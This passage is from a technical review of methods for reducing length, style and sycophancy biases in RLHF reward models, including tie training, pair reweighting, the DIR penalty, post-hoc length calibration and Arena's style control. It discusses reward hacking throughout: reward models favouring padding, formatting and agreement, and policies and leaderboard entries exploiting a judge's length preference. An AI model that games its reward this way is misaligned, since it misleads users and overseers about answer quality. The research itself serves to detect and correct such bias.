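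To find biases, the researchers ran the explainer on 50 pairs for each reward model. They kept a description only if it passed both tests and the reward model disagreed with the human preference on that pair, so the search relies on human labels. The six behaviours they kept for RM-Mistral-7B were padding, polished wording, repeating the user's details, straying into related topics, assertive phrasing and precise statements of uncertainty. The last is a questionable target, because a careful reader may want to know how uncertain an answer is.

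GPT-4o then added each behaviour to the rejected answers of 500 Skywork pairs. A second call to GPT-4o checked that the chosen answer was still better in substance and that only the rewritten answer showed the behaviour. Filtering removed most pairs, leaving 775 of about 3,000 for RM-Mistral-7B. He and colleagues trained the reward model on these and an equal number of ordinary pairs. They trained the control model on the same total number of pairs, all ordinary.

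The table gives accuracy on two benchmarks that test whether superficial features mislead a reward model.

| Reward model | Test | Before | Ordinary pairs | Half constructed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX (Llama 3) | RewardHackBench | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | RewardHackBench | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| Skywork V2 (1.7 billion parameters) | RewardHackBench | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |
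| FsfairX (Llama 3) | JudgeBiasBench | 62.6% | 65.1% | 70.4% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | JudgeBiasBench | 69.0% | 70.1% | 74.5% |
| Skywork V2 (1.7 billion parameters) | JudgeBiasBench | 75.8% | 76.4% | 76.6% |

The constructed pairs did better in all six comparisons, but ordinary pairs alone produced 60% to 70% of the improvement on RewardHackBench. On JudgeBiasBench, ordinary pairs produced about a third of the improvement for FsfairX and a fifth for RM-Mistral-7B. Without this control, the constructed pairs would have appeared to produce all of the improvement. Skywork V2, which had already been trained on the much larger curated collection, improved little with either kind of pair.

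Retraining on ordinary pairs helped most with off-topic answers, raising accuracy by 16 points for FsfairX and 22 for RM-Mistral-7B. On sycophantic answers, it lowered accuracy for all three reward models by 2 to 5 points, while the constructed mix raised accuracy above the starting level for two of the three. The drops fit the worry that ordinary labels reward agreement, but the evidence is thin because they amount to 5 to 11 items out of 210.

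The overall differences are also uncertain. He and colleagues give no error bars for this comparison, and their percentages are consistent with a test set of 967 items, where a three-point gap between two reward models could be due to chance. On JudgeBench, a test of general judgement, the constructed mix changed accuracy by −1.3 to +1.7 points.

This experiment comes closer than any other described here to giving both remedies an equal budget, but it doesn't quite test human preference data, because the ordinary pairs apparently came from the Skywork collection, where people supplied fewer than one label in ten. An equal number of careful human comparisons might have done better, or might have done worse on sycophancy.

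### Training on ties

Constructed pairs can avoid always counting against the feature if neither answer deserves to win. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, propose adding ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ in a spurious feature, with the winner picked at random. If a reward model scores the two answers $m$ points apart, its average loss on the tie is

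$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(m) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-m)$$

This is lowest at $m = 0$. Training on ties therefore moves the reward model towards giving the feature no weight, even where people prefer it, but not towards penalising it.

Moya and colleagues work mostly with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO scores each answer as $\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ times the KL penalty weight. It then applies the usual reward-model loss to the difference between two answers' scores, so the same reasoning applies to reward models.

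Their analysis explains when a bias survives any amount of data. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of quality, $c$, and a spurious feature, $s$. Let $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$ be the average differences between chosen and rejected answers on each, $\Sigma_{cc}$ and $\Sigma_{ss}$ the average squared differences, and $\Sigma_{cs}$ the average product of the two differences. Suppose there are $k$ ties for every ordinary pair, and let $T$ be the average squared difference in the spurious feature within ties. As long as score gaps are small, training gives the spurious feature a weight of about

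$$w_s = \frac{2\,(\Sigma_{cc}\,\mu_s - \Sigma_{cs}\,\mu_c)}{\Sigma_{cc}\,(\Sigma_{ss} + kT) - \Sigma_{cs}^2}$$

The number of pairs doesn't appear in this formula, so more data from the same source gives better estimates of the averages but doesn't change the spurious feature's weight. Ties shrink that weight by making the denominator larger. With $\Sigma_{cc} = \Sigma_{ss} = 1$, $\Sigma_{cs} = 0.5$, $\mu_c = 0.4$ and $\mu_s = 0.3$, and no ties, the spurious feature gets a weight of 0.27 and quality gets 0.67. If ties make up 30% of the data and their answers differ by 2 units on the spurious feature, the weights become 0.08 and 0.76.

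However, the numerator is zero when $\mu_s = \Sigma_{cs}\,\mu_c / \Sigma_{cc}$, which is 0.2 in the example. This happens when people judge only quality, their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and the reward model can measure quality exactly. Chosen answers may then be longer on average, but only because they are better, and the reward model learns to ignore length. A bias persists only if people prefer the feature itself or the reward model uses it as a stand-in for quality that it can't measure well.

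As with sycophancy, more votes from the same people can't remove the first cause, but they may help with the second. The features in the formula are fixed, whereas a neural network can learn to recognise quality better as it sees more pairs. That could be why length bias shrank slowly with more data in the reward models trained on forum votes.

Moya and colleagues tested the idea on a small neural network whose training data contained a strong spurious correlation. When they trained it only on ordinary pairs, its accuracy on test pairs that reversed the correlation stayed at about 25%, even as the data grew to 128,000 pairs. When a quarter of the training pairs were ties, accuracy reached about 70%.

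They also trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to choose the better of two hotels. Features such as price, distance and star rating determined the right choice, but seven irrelevant details, such as building age and lobby size, correlated almost perfectly with it in the training pairs. The baseline was trained the same way, but without ties.

| Test hotels | Ordinary pairs | With 30% ties |
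|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant details track quality, as in training | 92.3% | 92.4% |
| Irrelevant details unrelated to quality | 74.0% | 82.9% |
| Irrelevant details reversed | 64.2% | 86.7% |

In separate runs, making ties half of the data raised accuracy on the reversed hotels by 22 points, and the first 10% of ties gave half of that gain. All of these experiments used quality labels from a formula, so they don't show how well ties work alongside human votes.

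Some ties are also more useful for training than others. If the policy already scores both answers equally, training on the tie changes nothing. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) therefore rank candidate ties by the size of the score gap and train only on those with the largest gaps. In their version of the hotel task, training on 500 ties selected this way gave 92.1% accuracy on reversed hotels, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ties. In a second task, they inserted emojis into answers from a safety dataset so that the emojis usually appeared in the preferred answer in training and the rejected one in testing. Accuracy was 68.4% with selected ties and 59.3% with random ones.

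*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) uses a method that falls between ties and counterfactual augmentation. In every tie, it labels the answer with less of the biased style as chosen, but it weights these pairs so that the average style difference between chosen and rejected answers starts at zero. This sets $\mu_s$ to zero in the formula above. If good answers also tend to have more of the style, the numerator is negative, which would be a mild overcorrection.

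All these methods depend on someone recognising that two answers are equally good. This is easy with invented hotels but hard with real answers, where a longer version often contains more information. Moya and colleagues call constructing ties at scale an open problem. A reply to a commenter on *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a post about their paper, acknowledges a related limit. If developers can check only whether answers look good after careful inspection, ties can reduce reliance on signs of quality that are easier to check, but can't improve the model beyond what the inspection can detect.

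### Reweighting the pairs already in the dataset

Developers can also keep the answers and labels unchanged and adjust how much weight each pair gets. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) did this in *Patterning in Practice* for a reward model built on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and trained on the Skywork collection. The method resembles Min and colleagues' search for biased labels, but it adjusts weights across the whole dataset.

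Their target comes from RM-Bench, which has its answers in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. The correct answer has the more elaborate style on the Easy split, the styles match on the Normal split, and the wrong answer has the more elaborate style on the Hard split. A reward model that ignored style would do about equally well on all three splits.

Wang, Donoway and Murfet first train the reward model normally, then sample many slightly altered versions of it. For training pair $j$ and benchmark split $i$, they compute the susceptibility

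$$\chi_{ij} = -\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\phi_i,\; \ell_j - L\big)$$

where $\phi_i$ is the loss on the split, $\ell_j$ the loss on the pair and $L$ the average training loss. If the alterations that raise the loss on a pair also tend to raise the loss on the Hard split, the susceptibility is negative, and giving that pair more weight should improve the Hard result. The researchers then specify the change they want, which is worse results on Easy and better ones on Hard, and solve for the weights that should produce it. Finally, they train a new reward model on the reweighted pairs.

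They tried one target with three losses, one for each split, and another with fifteen losses, which also divides each split by type of prompt. The accuracies are averages over five runs.

| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% | 77.4% |
| Three-part target | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 76.0% |
| Fifteen-part target | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% | 73.1% |

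With the three-part target, the gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 45 points to 17, so style misled the reward model much less. But accuracy rose on Hard by about as much as it fell on Easy, and it fell slightly where the styles matched, so the model did not get better at judging content. The fifteen-part target gave a small improvement overall but lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3 points. RewardBench 2 is the more independent check, because the target came from RM-Bench, which was also used as a test.

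Because each weight belongs to a specific pair, the researchers could trace side effects to particular pairs. The three-part target had greatly reduced accuracy on safety prompts that should be answered. They found that a small class of training pairs accounted for most of the drop, which led them to the finer target. The weights also worked for Gemma models with 2 and 27 billion parameters without being recomputed, and partly for a Llama model, which suggests that much of the style bias lies in the data.

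Wang, Donoway and Murfet offer reweighting as an alternative to collecting and filtering more pairs, which is expensive. Collecting and filtering has achieved more so far. The 3-billion-parameter Skywork model trained on the collection of 26 million pairs scored 81.1 overall on RM-Bench, compared with at most 68.6 in their experiments. However, the two reward models differ in their starting language model as well as their data.

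### A penalty in the training loss

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, add a second goal to training, which is for the reward model's choice to carry as little information as possible about a named attribute $b$, such as which answer is longer. Their method, called DIR, leaves the pairs and their weights unchanged.

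A small classifier $q$ tries to guess $b$ from $h$, the difference between the reward model's internal representations of the two answers. For a batch of $B$ pairs, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{preference}} + \frac{\lambda}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\Big[\log q(b_i \mid h_i) - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}\log q(b_j \mid h_i)\Big]$$

The bracket compares how well the classifier predicts a pair's own attribute with how well the same prediction fits the rest of the batch. If the representation carries no information about length, the difference averages zero. The published formula has the opposite sign, which would make the bias worse, but the text makes the intention clear. Training alternates between the classifier and the reward model. Unlike a penalty on the correlation between length and score, this penalty can also detect nonlinear relationships. But if longer answers really are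 better, a large $\lambda$ will also remove some of the quality signal.

Li and colleagues tested for length bias by training reward models on the Skywork collection and measuring the correlation between length and score on RM-Bench. The correlation was 0.533 with ordinary training and 0.468 with DIR, the lowest of the methods they compared, so most of it remained. The chosen answers in the training data were shorter on average than the rejected ones, at 623 tokens against 707 with the prompt included, which is further evidence that a reward model can come to favour length even when the labels don't favour it.

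They also trained policies against these reward models, starting from a Llama model. The DIR policy averaged 66.2 on nine tests of knowledge and reasoning, while the policy trained with the public Skywork reward model averaged 63.3 and those trained with four other debiasing methods averaged between 61.4 and 63.9. The DIR policy's answers averaged 679 tokens, compared with 754 for the baseline. Later work on a length penalty raises the question of what else such optimisation changes.

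The sycophancy test was cruder because it used a fixed opening phrase, which is much easier to identify than agreement with a false belief. Li and colleagues added "Yes, you are right" to the start of some answers in a preference dataset, more often the chosen ones, then tested the reward models with the phrase attached to rejected answers. When 40% of the training data was affected and the phrase was in the chosen answer 70% of the time, accuracy was 82.6% with ordinary training and 88.6% with DIR.

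To test DIR on formatting bias, researchers planted two false patterns in a dataset of about 71,600 pairs. In 0.7% of the training pairs, an answer with bold text beat an identical answer without bold, and in 1.4%, a list won for no good reason. The ordinary reward model then preferred bold text 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time. DIR reduced these figures to 51.2% and 52.0%. Deleting the planted pairs reduced the bias about as much, to 49.0% and 52.5%, but it lowered RewardBench accuracy and is possible only when developers know which pairs are at fault.

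This is also the most direct evidence so far that reward models can turn a slight bias in the data into a strong preference. About 500 pairs that differed only in bold text moved the skew by 40 points. Bharadwaj and colleagues needed a similar number of constructed pairs to move it in the opposite direction.

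## Subtracting length from reward scores after training

Post-hoc reward calibration adjusts scores that a reward model has already produced, so it doesn't require access to the model's parameters or the computing power to retrain it. Huang and colleagues use it mainly against length bias, and they corrected about 300,000 scores in 30 seconds on a single processor. They used no human labels, so the method doesn't show whether people value the extra length.

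### Splitting a score in two

Huang and colleagues assume that a score is the sum of a true reward $r^*$ and a bias $b$ that depends only on the answer's length $\ell$, measured in characters:

$$r(x,y) = r^*(x,y) + b(\ell(y))$$

The task is to estimate the difference in length bias, $b(\ell_1) - b(\ell_2)$, for each pair of answers and subtract it from the difference between their scores. Three assumptions make this possible. The most important is independence, which means that longer answers in the sample have the same true reward, on average, as shorter ones. The sample must also contain enough answers near every length. Finally, the bias must change slowly with length, so that answers of similar length have a similar bias.

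Under these assumptions, the average score of answers near a given length shows the bias at that length, apart from a constant that cancels when one score is subtracted from another. The simpler of the two estimates uses this directly:

$$\hat b(\ell) = \text{average of } r(x,y) \text{ over answers with } |\ell(y) - \ell| < d$$

Huang and colleagues set the distance $d$ to the average length difference within pairs and left a pair uncorrected if fewer than ten answers were within that distance.

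Suppose answers near 500 characters average a reward of 1.0 and those near 1,500 average 2.2. A short answer scores 1.4 and a long one scores 2.0, so the long answer leads by 0.6. Subtracting the average reward for each length leaves the short answer with 0.4 and the long one with -0.2, so the short answer now leads by 0.6.

The choice of $d$ is awkward. A wide window mixes answers with different biases, and a narrow one may contain too few answers for a reliable average. The second estimate, locally weighted regression, reduces this problem by fitting a straight line around each length instead of taking an average. It uses a fixed fraction of the sample, the answers closest in length, and gives the closest ones the most weight:

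$$\min_{\beta_0,\,\beta_1} \sum_j w_j \big(r_j - \beta_0 - \beta_1 \ell_j\big)^2, \qquad w_j = \left(1 - \left(\frac{|\ell_j - \ell|}{D}\right)^3\right)^3$$

$D$ is the distance to the farthest answer used. An answer at half that distance has a weight of 0.67, and one at the full distance has a weight of zero. The estimated bias is the height of the fitted line at $\ell$. The procedure then repeats the fit several times, giving less weight to answers whose scores are far from the line, so a few extreme scores can't distort the line. Because each length has its own line, the estimate can follow a curve.

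### When longer answers really are better

If the independence assumption fails, the correction removes quality along with bias. The average score at a given length is really

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid \ell] = \mathbb{E}[r^* \mid \ell] + b(\ell)$$

and both methods subtract the whole of it. In the example, the average rose by 1.2 between 500 and 1,500 characters. Suppose 0.8 of that came from longer answers being more thorough, and only 0.4 was bias. The right correction would subtract 0.4 and leave the long answer ahead by 0.2. The method subtracts 1.2 and puts the short answer first, which is an overcorrection.

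Both cases produce the same scores, so no amount of scored data can show which one applies. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) make this point about natural answers in general, since their length and content vary together. They therefore build counterfactual pairs, some that differ mainly in length and others mainly in content. If a reward model preferred the longer answer in a pair, they change the lengths, keep the content fixed, and check whether the preference reverses. If it reverses in more than half of these comparisons, they count the original preference as length bias.

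Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption can fail, for example when every prompt asks for a concise answer. To handle such cases, they multiply the estimated bias by a calibration constant $\gamma$ before subtracting it. Setting $\gamma = 1$ subtracts the full estimate, and $\gamma = 0$ subtracts nothing. In the example where only 0.4 of the 1.2 was bias, the right value is one third. Finding that value requires outside knowledge of how quality varies with length, and human preference data is an obvious source.

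### Thirty-three reward models on RewardBench

In the first of three tests, Huang and colleagues corrected the scores of 33 public reward models on RewardBench. They estimated the bias from the benchmark's 5,970 answers without using the labels that mark which answer is better. This makes the test fairer than that of the style correction on the forum-trained reward models, where the correction's weights were fitted to the test labels.

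Local regression raised the RewardBench score by 2.93 points on average, though it lowered the score for five models, by about one point at worst. The best variant, which subtracted a fixed length penalty before applying local regression, gained 3.11 points. The extra gain is hard to explain from the method as described, because a local linear fit should absorb a linear penalty completely, leaving the corrected scores unchanged.

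Before correction, the absolute correlation between length and reward averaged 0.293 across the models. Local averaging reduced it to 0.039 and local regression to 0.023. These low values confirm that the fitted curve captured the relationship between length and score, but they were almost guaranteed because the researchers fitted the curve to the same answers. The correlation would have been just as low if the correction had removed real differences in quality.

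The accuracy gains are better evidence, but some of the gain may come just from favouring short answers. Always picking the shorter answer gives the right choice on 60% of RewardBench pairs, and on about 90% in the hard chat section. The best average result came at $\gamma = 1.4$, which subtracts more than the entire estimated bias. Huang and colleagues conclude that the ideal correlation between length and reward on this benchmark is slightly negative. On a test set where the longer answer is usually better, the same correction could lower accuracy.

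The gains went mainly to the models that needed correction. In the hard chat section, a model's preference for length had a 0.76 correlation with its improvement, and the correction reversed few pairwise rankings for models with little length bias. Correcting for the number of lists also raised scores, by 1.86 points on average. Correcting for length and formatting together raised them by 2.58 points, less than correcting for length alone, perhaps because the two features overlap.

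Local averaging was less reliable than local regression. Huang and colleagues also tested 46 policies trained with DPO, using the policies' implicit scores as rewards. Local regression improved the policies by about 1.6 points on average. Local averaging also helped most of them, but it reduced one from 71.5 to 49.9, no better than guessing.

### Why one length penalty doesn't suit every model

A fixed penalty is the simplest alternative. It subtracts the same amount for every character:

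$$\hat r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \alpha\,\ell(y)$$

Huang and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.001$, a value from earlier work, so 1,000 extra characters lower a score by one point. In the example, the long answer would go from leading by 0.6 to trailing by 0.4.

However, reward models differ widely in the range of their scores. If another reward model ranked all answers identically but with score gaps ten times as large, the long answer would lead by 6, and a one-point penalty would hardly matter. If the gaps were ten times smaller, the lead would be 0.06, and the penalty would make the model rank answers almost entirely by length, shortest first. Local regression avoids this problem because it estimates the bias from the scores themselves, so the correction scales with them.

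Reward models also differ in how strongly they favour length, and some already prefer shorter answers. A penalty strengthens that bias, whereas local regression would raise the scores of longer answers. Across the 33 models, the fixed penalty reduced the average correlation only from 0.293 to 0.209, partly because it left some models preferring short answers.

The right coefficient $\alpha$ also depends on how much the answers differ in length. About 60% of RewardBench pairs differ by less than 600 characters, but fewer than 40% do on AlpacaEval, a benchmark for comparing language models. The same $\alpha$ therefore has a larger effect on AlpacaEval. The fixed penalty raised RewardBench scores noticeably, so it is a reasonable baseline, but a developer would need to tune $\alpha$ for each reward model and type of answer.

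### Length-controlled win rates

The second and third tests use AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions that has its own length correction. A version of GPT-4 compares each language model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. A language model's win rate is the average probability that GPT-4 prefers its answer to the baseline's.

AlpacaEval's original win rate was easy to manipulate. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) compared the baseline model's standard answers with those it gave when asked to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. The concise answers had a win rate of 22.9%, and the detailed ones 64.3%. AlpacaEval's designers had left length uncorrected because people showed a similar preference for longer answers in the data they analysed. Once the benchmark became a public leaderboard, developers could exploit the judge's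 preference in ways that probably wouldn't have worked on people.

Dubois and colleagues fit a regression to the judge's choices. For model $m$, baseline $b$ and instruction $x$,

$$P(m \text{ wins}) = \sigma\Big(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_m \tanh\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s} + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,d_x\Big)$$

The first part is the difference in overall strength, the middle part is the effect of length, and the last part adjusts for the difficulty $d_x$ of the instruction. In the middle part, $s$ is the standard deviation of the length difference, and the tanh function levels off, so each further increase in length matters less. Setting the middle part to zero, as if both answers were equally long, gives the length-controlled win rate.

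With this correction, the baseline model's win rate varied only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Across 38 language models, the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's ranking from human votes rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the evidence for a real difference is moderate (p = 0.07). The human votes were not corrected for length, so the closer match suggests that the AI judge favored longer answers more than people did.

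The regression can separate length from strength only if some of a model's answers are longer than the baseline's and some are shorter. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this. If a model's answers are always longer, the estimate depends on an extrapolation that no data supports. Some length-controlled win rates may therefore be wrong, particularly for policies whose answers have become uniformly long or short through training.

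### Ranking 184 language models

For the second test, Huang and colleagues replaced AlpacaEval's judge with reward models. They examined the ten reward models that give each answer a score and rank highest on RewardBench, and found strong length bias in eight. They used these eight to score answers from 184 language models, then ranked the language models by predicted win rate against the baseline.

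After local regression, the rankings generally agreed better with both Chatbot Arena and the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval. The best correlation with a Chatbot Arena ranking was 0.975. Local regression did about as well as the regression of Dubois and colleagues applied to the same reward models. Their regression requires knowing which language model wrote each answer, so it can't correct reward scores in general, while local regression requires only scores and lengths.

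The corrected win rates were also harder to manipulate. Huang and colleagues asked five language models for concise, ordinary and detailed answers and measured how much each model's win rate varied. The variation was between 9.0% and 11.8% for the eight reward models after local regression, and between 12.1% and 37.8% after the fixed penalty. The penalty did worst on Eurus-RM-7b, where it had no visible effect on the rankings.

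Chatbot Arena also publishes a ranking that corrects the human votes for length. The corrected reward models usually agreed better with that ranking than with the uncorrected one from the same month. Removing the effect of length thus brought the models closer to human votes corrected for length, but not necessarily closer to what people actually choose.

### Training on corrected scores

The third test used the corrected scores to train policies. Huang and colleagues took about 60,000 prompts, each with five answers written by the policy they were going to train. For each prompt, the highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a preference pair for DPO. They repeated this for two policies and two reward models, with and without local regression.

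| Policy and reward model | Win rate, original scores | Win rate, corrected scores | Answer length, original | Answer length, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B), FsfairX | 41.8% | 51.4% | 2,404 | 1,867 |
| Llama 3 (8B), GRM | 41.0% | 50.5% | 2,438 | 1,858 |
| Gemma 2 (9B), FsfairX | 62.8% | 69.5% | 2,365 | 1,798 |
| Gemma 2 (9B), GRM | 63.2% | 70.5% | 2,106 | 1,780 |

The correction improved the length-controlled win rate by 7 to 10 points and shortened the answers, measured in characters, by 15% to 24%. The fixed penalty came within about two points of local regression for Llama with GRM and Gemma with FsfairX, so most of the benefit for those two pairs came from penalising length at all rather than from estimating the bias precisely.

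A length-controlled win rate is a sensible measure here, because an uncorrected one would reward the bias that the method removes. But it comes from an AI judge and is itself corrected for length, so if people value some of the extra detail, it won't show the loss. The results on eight other benchmarks, covering knowledge, mathematics and reasoning, are more independent. DPO lowered the average score on these, in one case from 63.7 to 55.3, but training on corrected scores made the drop smaller, so shortening the answers didn't reduce general ability.

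None of the three tests used best-of-N. A later retest did, and it found overconfidence as a side effect. The three tests also don't show whether corrected scores match human choices better on ordinary preference pairs.

### Fitting a curve and retraining

A different way of correcting for length does report accuracy on ordinary human comparisons. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, estimate the bias with a small neural network and then retrain the reward model, so their method isn't post-hoc. They first train a reward model normally on 30,000 pairs from HH. The small network sees only an answer's length and learns to predict a value $\hat r$ that correlates as strongly as possible with the reward model's score. The reward model then trains on the loss

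$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{preference}} + \big|\rho(r, \hat r)\big|$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the score and the prediction from length. The two networks take turns, switching every eight training steps, so the small one keeps track of whatever length bias remains.

The fitted curve rises almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then flattens and in some cases falls slightly. A fixed penalty steep enough to cancel the bias in short answers would therefore lower the scores of long answers too much. Local regression can also follow a curve like this one, although Zhao and colleagues criticise it for assuming straight lines within each neighbourhood. They compared their method with a fixed penalty and with ODIN, a reward model that has separate outputs for length and quality, but not with local regression.

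The table gives accuracy on held-out HH pairs, first for all of them and then separately by which answer people chose.

| Reward model | All pairs | People chose the longer answer | People chose the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, ordinary training | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% |
| Qwen, fixed penalty | 70.5% | 79.8% | 59.0% |
| Qwen, ODIN | 70.1% | 78.6% | 59.5% |
| Qwen, fitted curve | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% |
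| Gemma, ordinary training | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| Gemma, fixed penalty | 67.3% | 79.4% | 51.8% |
| Gemma, ODIN | 67.8% | 76.8% | 56.7% |
| Gemma, fitted curve | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

People chose the longer answer in 58% of the pairs. If we ignore the few pairs of equal length, these accuracies imply that the fitted curve reduced the rate from about 65% to 57% for the Qwen-based model and from about 69% to 54% for Gemma. The correction thus brought both reward models closer to the human rate, which met the standard of a matched rate, but it did not improve pairwise agreement. Miscalibration stayed at about 30% for Qwen and 33% for Gemma because the correction replaced over-rewards with a similar number of under-rewards.

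Policies still benefited from the fitted curve. When the Qwen-based reward models chose the best of eight answers, the length-controlled win rate against the policy's ordinary answers rose from 68.3% with ordinary training to 72.6% with the fitted curve, and the chosen answers shrank from 148 tokens to 125. After DPO, the win rate was 62.2% with the curve, up from 58.6% without it, and the average length fell from 254 tokens to 174. Results for Gemma changed in the same direction.

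Zhao and colleagues also question whether zero correlation is the right target. They note that people often favour detailed answers, which tend to be longer, and that users sometimes ask for more detail. In their training, the human comparisons counteract the penalty, which may be why the reward models ended up near the human rate rather than at an even split.

### Correcting the human votes

Chatbot Arena applies a similar correction to the votes of people. The site ranks language models with a Bradley–Terry model, in which each model has a strength $\theta$. In August 2024, its operators added the style of the two answers, as described in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024):

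$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\theta_A - \theta_B + \sum_{k=1}^{4} w_k z_k\Big)$$

The four features $z_k$ are the differences between the two answers in length, headers, bold text and lists. Each difference is divided by their total, so 20 tokens against 40 counts as a much larger gap than 500 against 520. The regression estimates the strengths and the style weights together from the votes, and the style-controlled ranking uses only the strengths.

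Length had the largest weight, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. All else being equal, one unit of the normalised length difference therefore raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 56%. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the weight for lists rose to 0.111, so much of the apparent preference for lists was a preference for longer answers. The correction moved GPT-4o mini from sixth place to eleventh and Grok-2 mini from sixth to eighteenth, while Claude 3 Opus rose from sixteenth to tenth.

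A later dataset shows an even clearer link between length and votes. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard built from comparisons that users make during ordinary chats. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won only 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67% of the time. Correcting for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth.

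These results don't show that the voters were wrong. Because the regression includes each model's overall strength, the length weight depends on how votes between the same models vary with answer length. But a model's longest answers may also have the most substance, and the regression would then attribute some of the effect of that substance to style. LMSYS notes, for example, that step-by-step reasoning could make an answer both longer and better. The independence problem therefore affects human votes in the same way as reward scores.

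Scale AI's correction for loading time may have this problem. Users preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that users associated the wait with more careful work, but admits that an unmeasured factor could explain the preference. Models that reason before answering are slower, and did better on difficult prompts in Scale AI's data. Treating loading time as only a matter of style lowers these models' ranking, even where the extra time improved the answer.

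Independence is easier to defend for some other features, such as an answer's position on the screen. Arena (formerly LMArena) found in 2026 that some of its voters favoured the answer on the left, and it added a term to absorb this, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. An answer doesn't get better by appearing on the left, so removing that effect loses nothing of value as long as the placement is random. Removing the effect of length might lose something of value, and that effect also varies by task. In August 2025, the *Leaderboard Changelog* reported that style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat, and LMArena made the uncorrected ranking the default for search.

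Style control changes the ranking of language models but not the individual votes. A developer could use the same idea when training a reward model on human votes, by fitting a length term alongside the score and leaving that term out when using the reward model. This matters more now that Arena trains reward models on its votes. According to its *Product Changelog*, Arena has used them since July 2026 to rank new language models before enough people have voted. Unless someone corrects for length, these reward models will also learn the voters' preference for longer answers.

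## Removing bias from a reward model's internal activations

A developer can subtract the effect of length from a reward score because length is easy to count, but hedging and flattery are harder to measure. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only two sets of example answers, one with the feature and one without. The method uses these examples to find how the reward model represents the feature internally, then removes that part of the representation before the model computes a score. The model's parameters stay unchanged, but the developer needs access to its internals.

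### Finding a direction and projecting it out

A reward model turns the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, called activations, before it outputs a score. Fein and colleagues take the final layer's activations at the last token as a vector $h$. In most reward models, the score is a weighted sum of these numbers plus a constant, $r = w^\top h + b$.

To find the direction that represents a feature, they average the activations of the answers with the feature, subtract the average for the answers without it, and scale the result to length 1:

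$$p = \frac{\bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-}}{\lVert \bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-} \rVert}$$

The product $p^\top h$ measures how far an answer's activations extend in that direction. Projection subtracts this component:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h - \alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$, as in nearly all the tests, removes the entire component along $p$. To correct several biases at once, the method first makes their directions perpendicular to each other.

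Suppose a reward model had only two activations, with weights $w = (1, 0.5)$ and $b = 0$. The activations average (4, 6) for verbose answers and (1, 2) for concise ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so $p = (0.6, 0.8)$.

| Answer | Activations | Score | Component along $p$ | After projection | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbose, wrong | (5, 5) | 7.5 | 7.0 | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.5 |
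| Concise, correct | (3, 0) | 3.0 | 1.8 | (1.92, −1.44) | 1.2 |

The wrong answer had won because of its verbosity, and after projection the correct answer wins. Combining the formulas shows why:

$$r_{\text{new}} = r - \alpha\,(p^\top h)(w^\top p)$$

The factor $w^\top p$, which is 1 here, is how much the reward model's score rises with each unit of verbosity. If the model penalises verbosity, this factor is negative and the same projection raises the scores of verbose answers.

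Projection also removes anything else that lies along $p$. If thoroughness lies along the same direction as padding, thorough answers are no longer rewarded for being thorough. The examples therefore need to differ in the feature and in as little else as possible.

### Newer reward models that penalise verbosity

Fein and colleagues tested length bias on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. A Llama model attempted each problem 100 times, and they took one correct and one incorrect solution per problem, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively. The same model then expanded each correct solution to an average of 477 words. Padding doesn't make a correct solution wrong, so an unbiased reward model should prefer the expanded solution to the incorrect one as often as it prefers the original.

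The table gives the share of problems on which each reward model preferred the correct solution.

| Reward model | Concise, before | Concise, after projection | Verbose, before | Verbose, after projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 78.9% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
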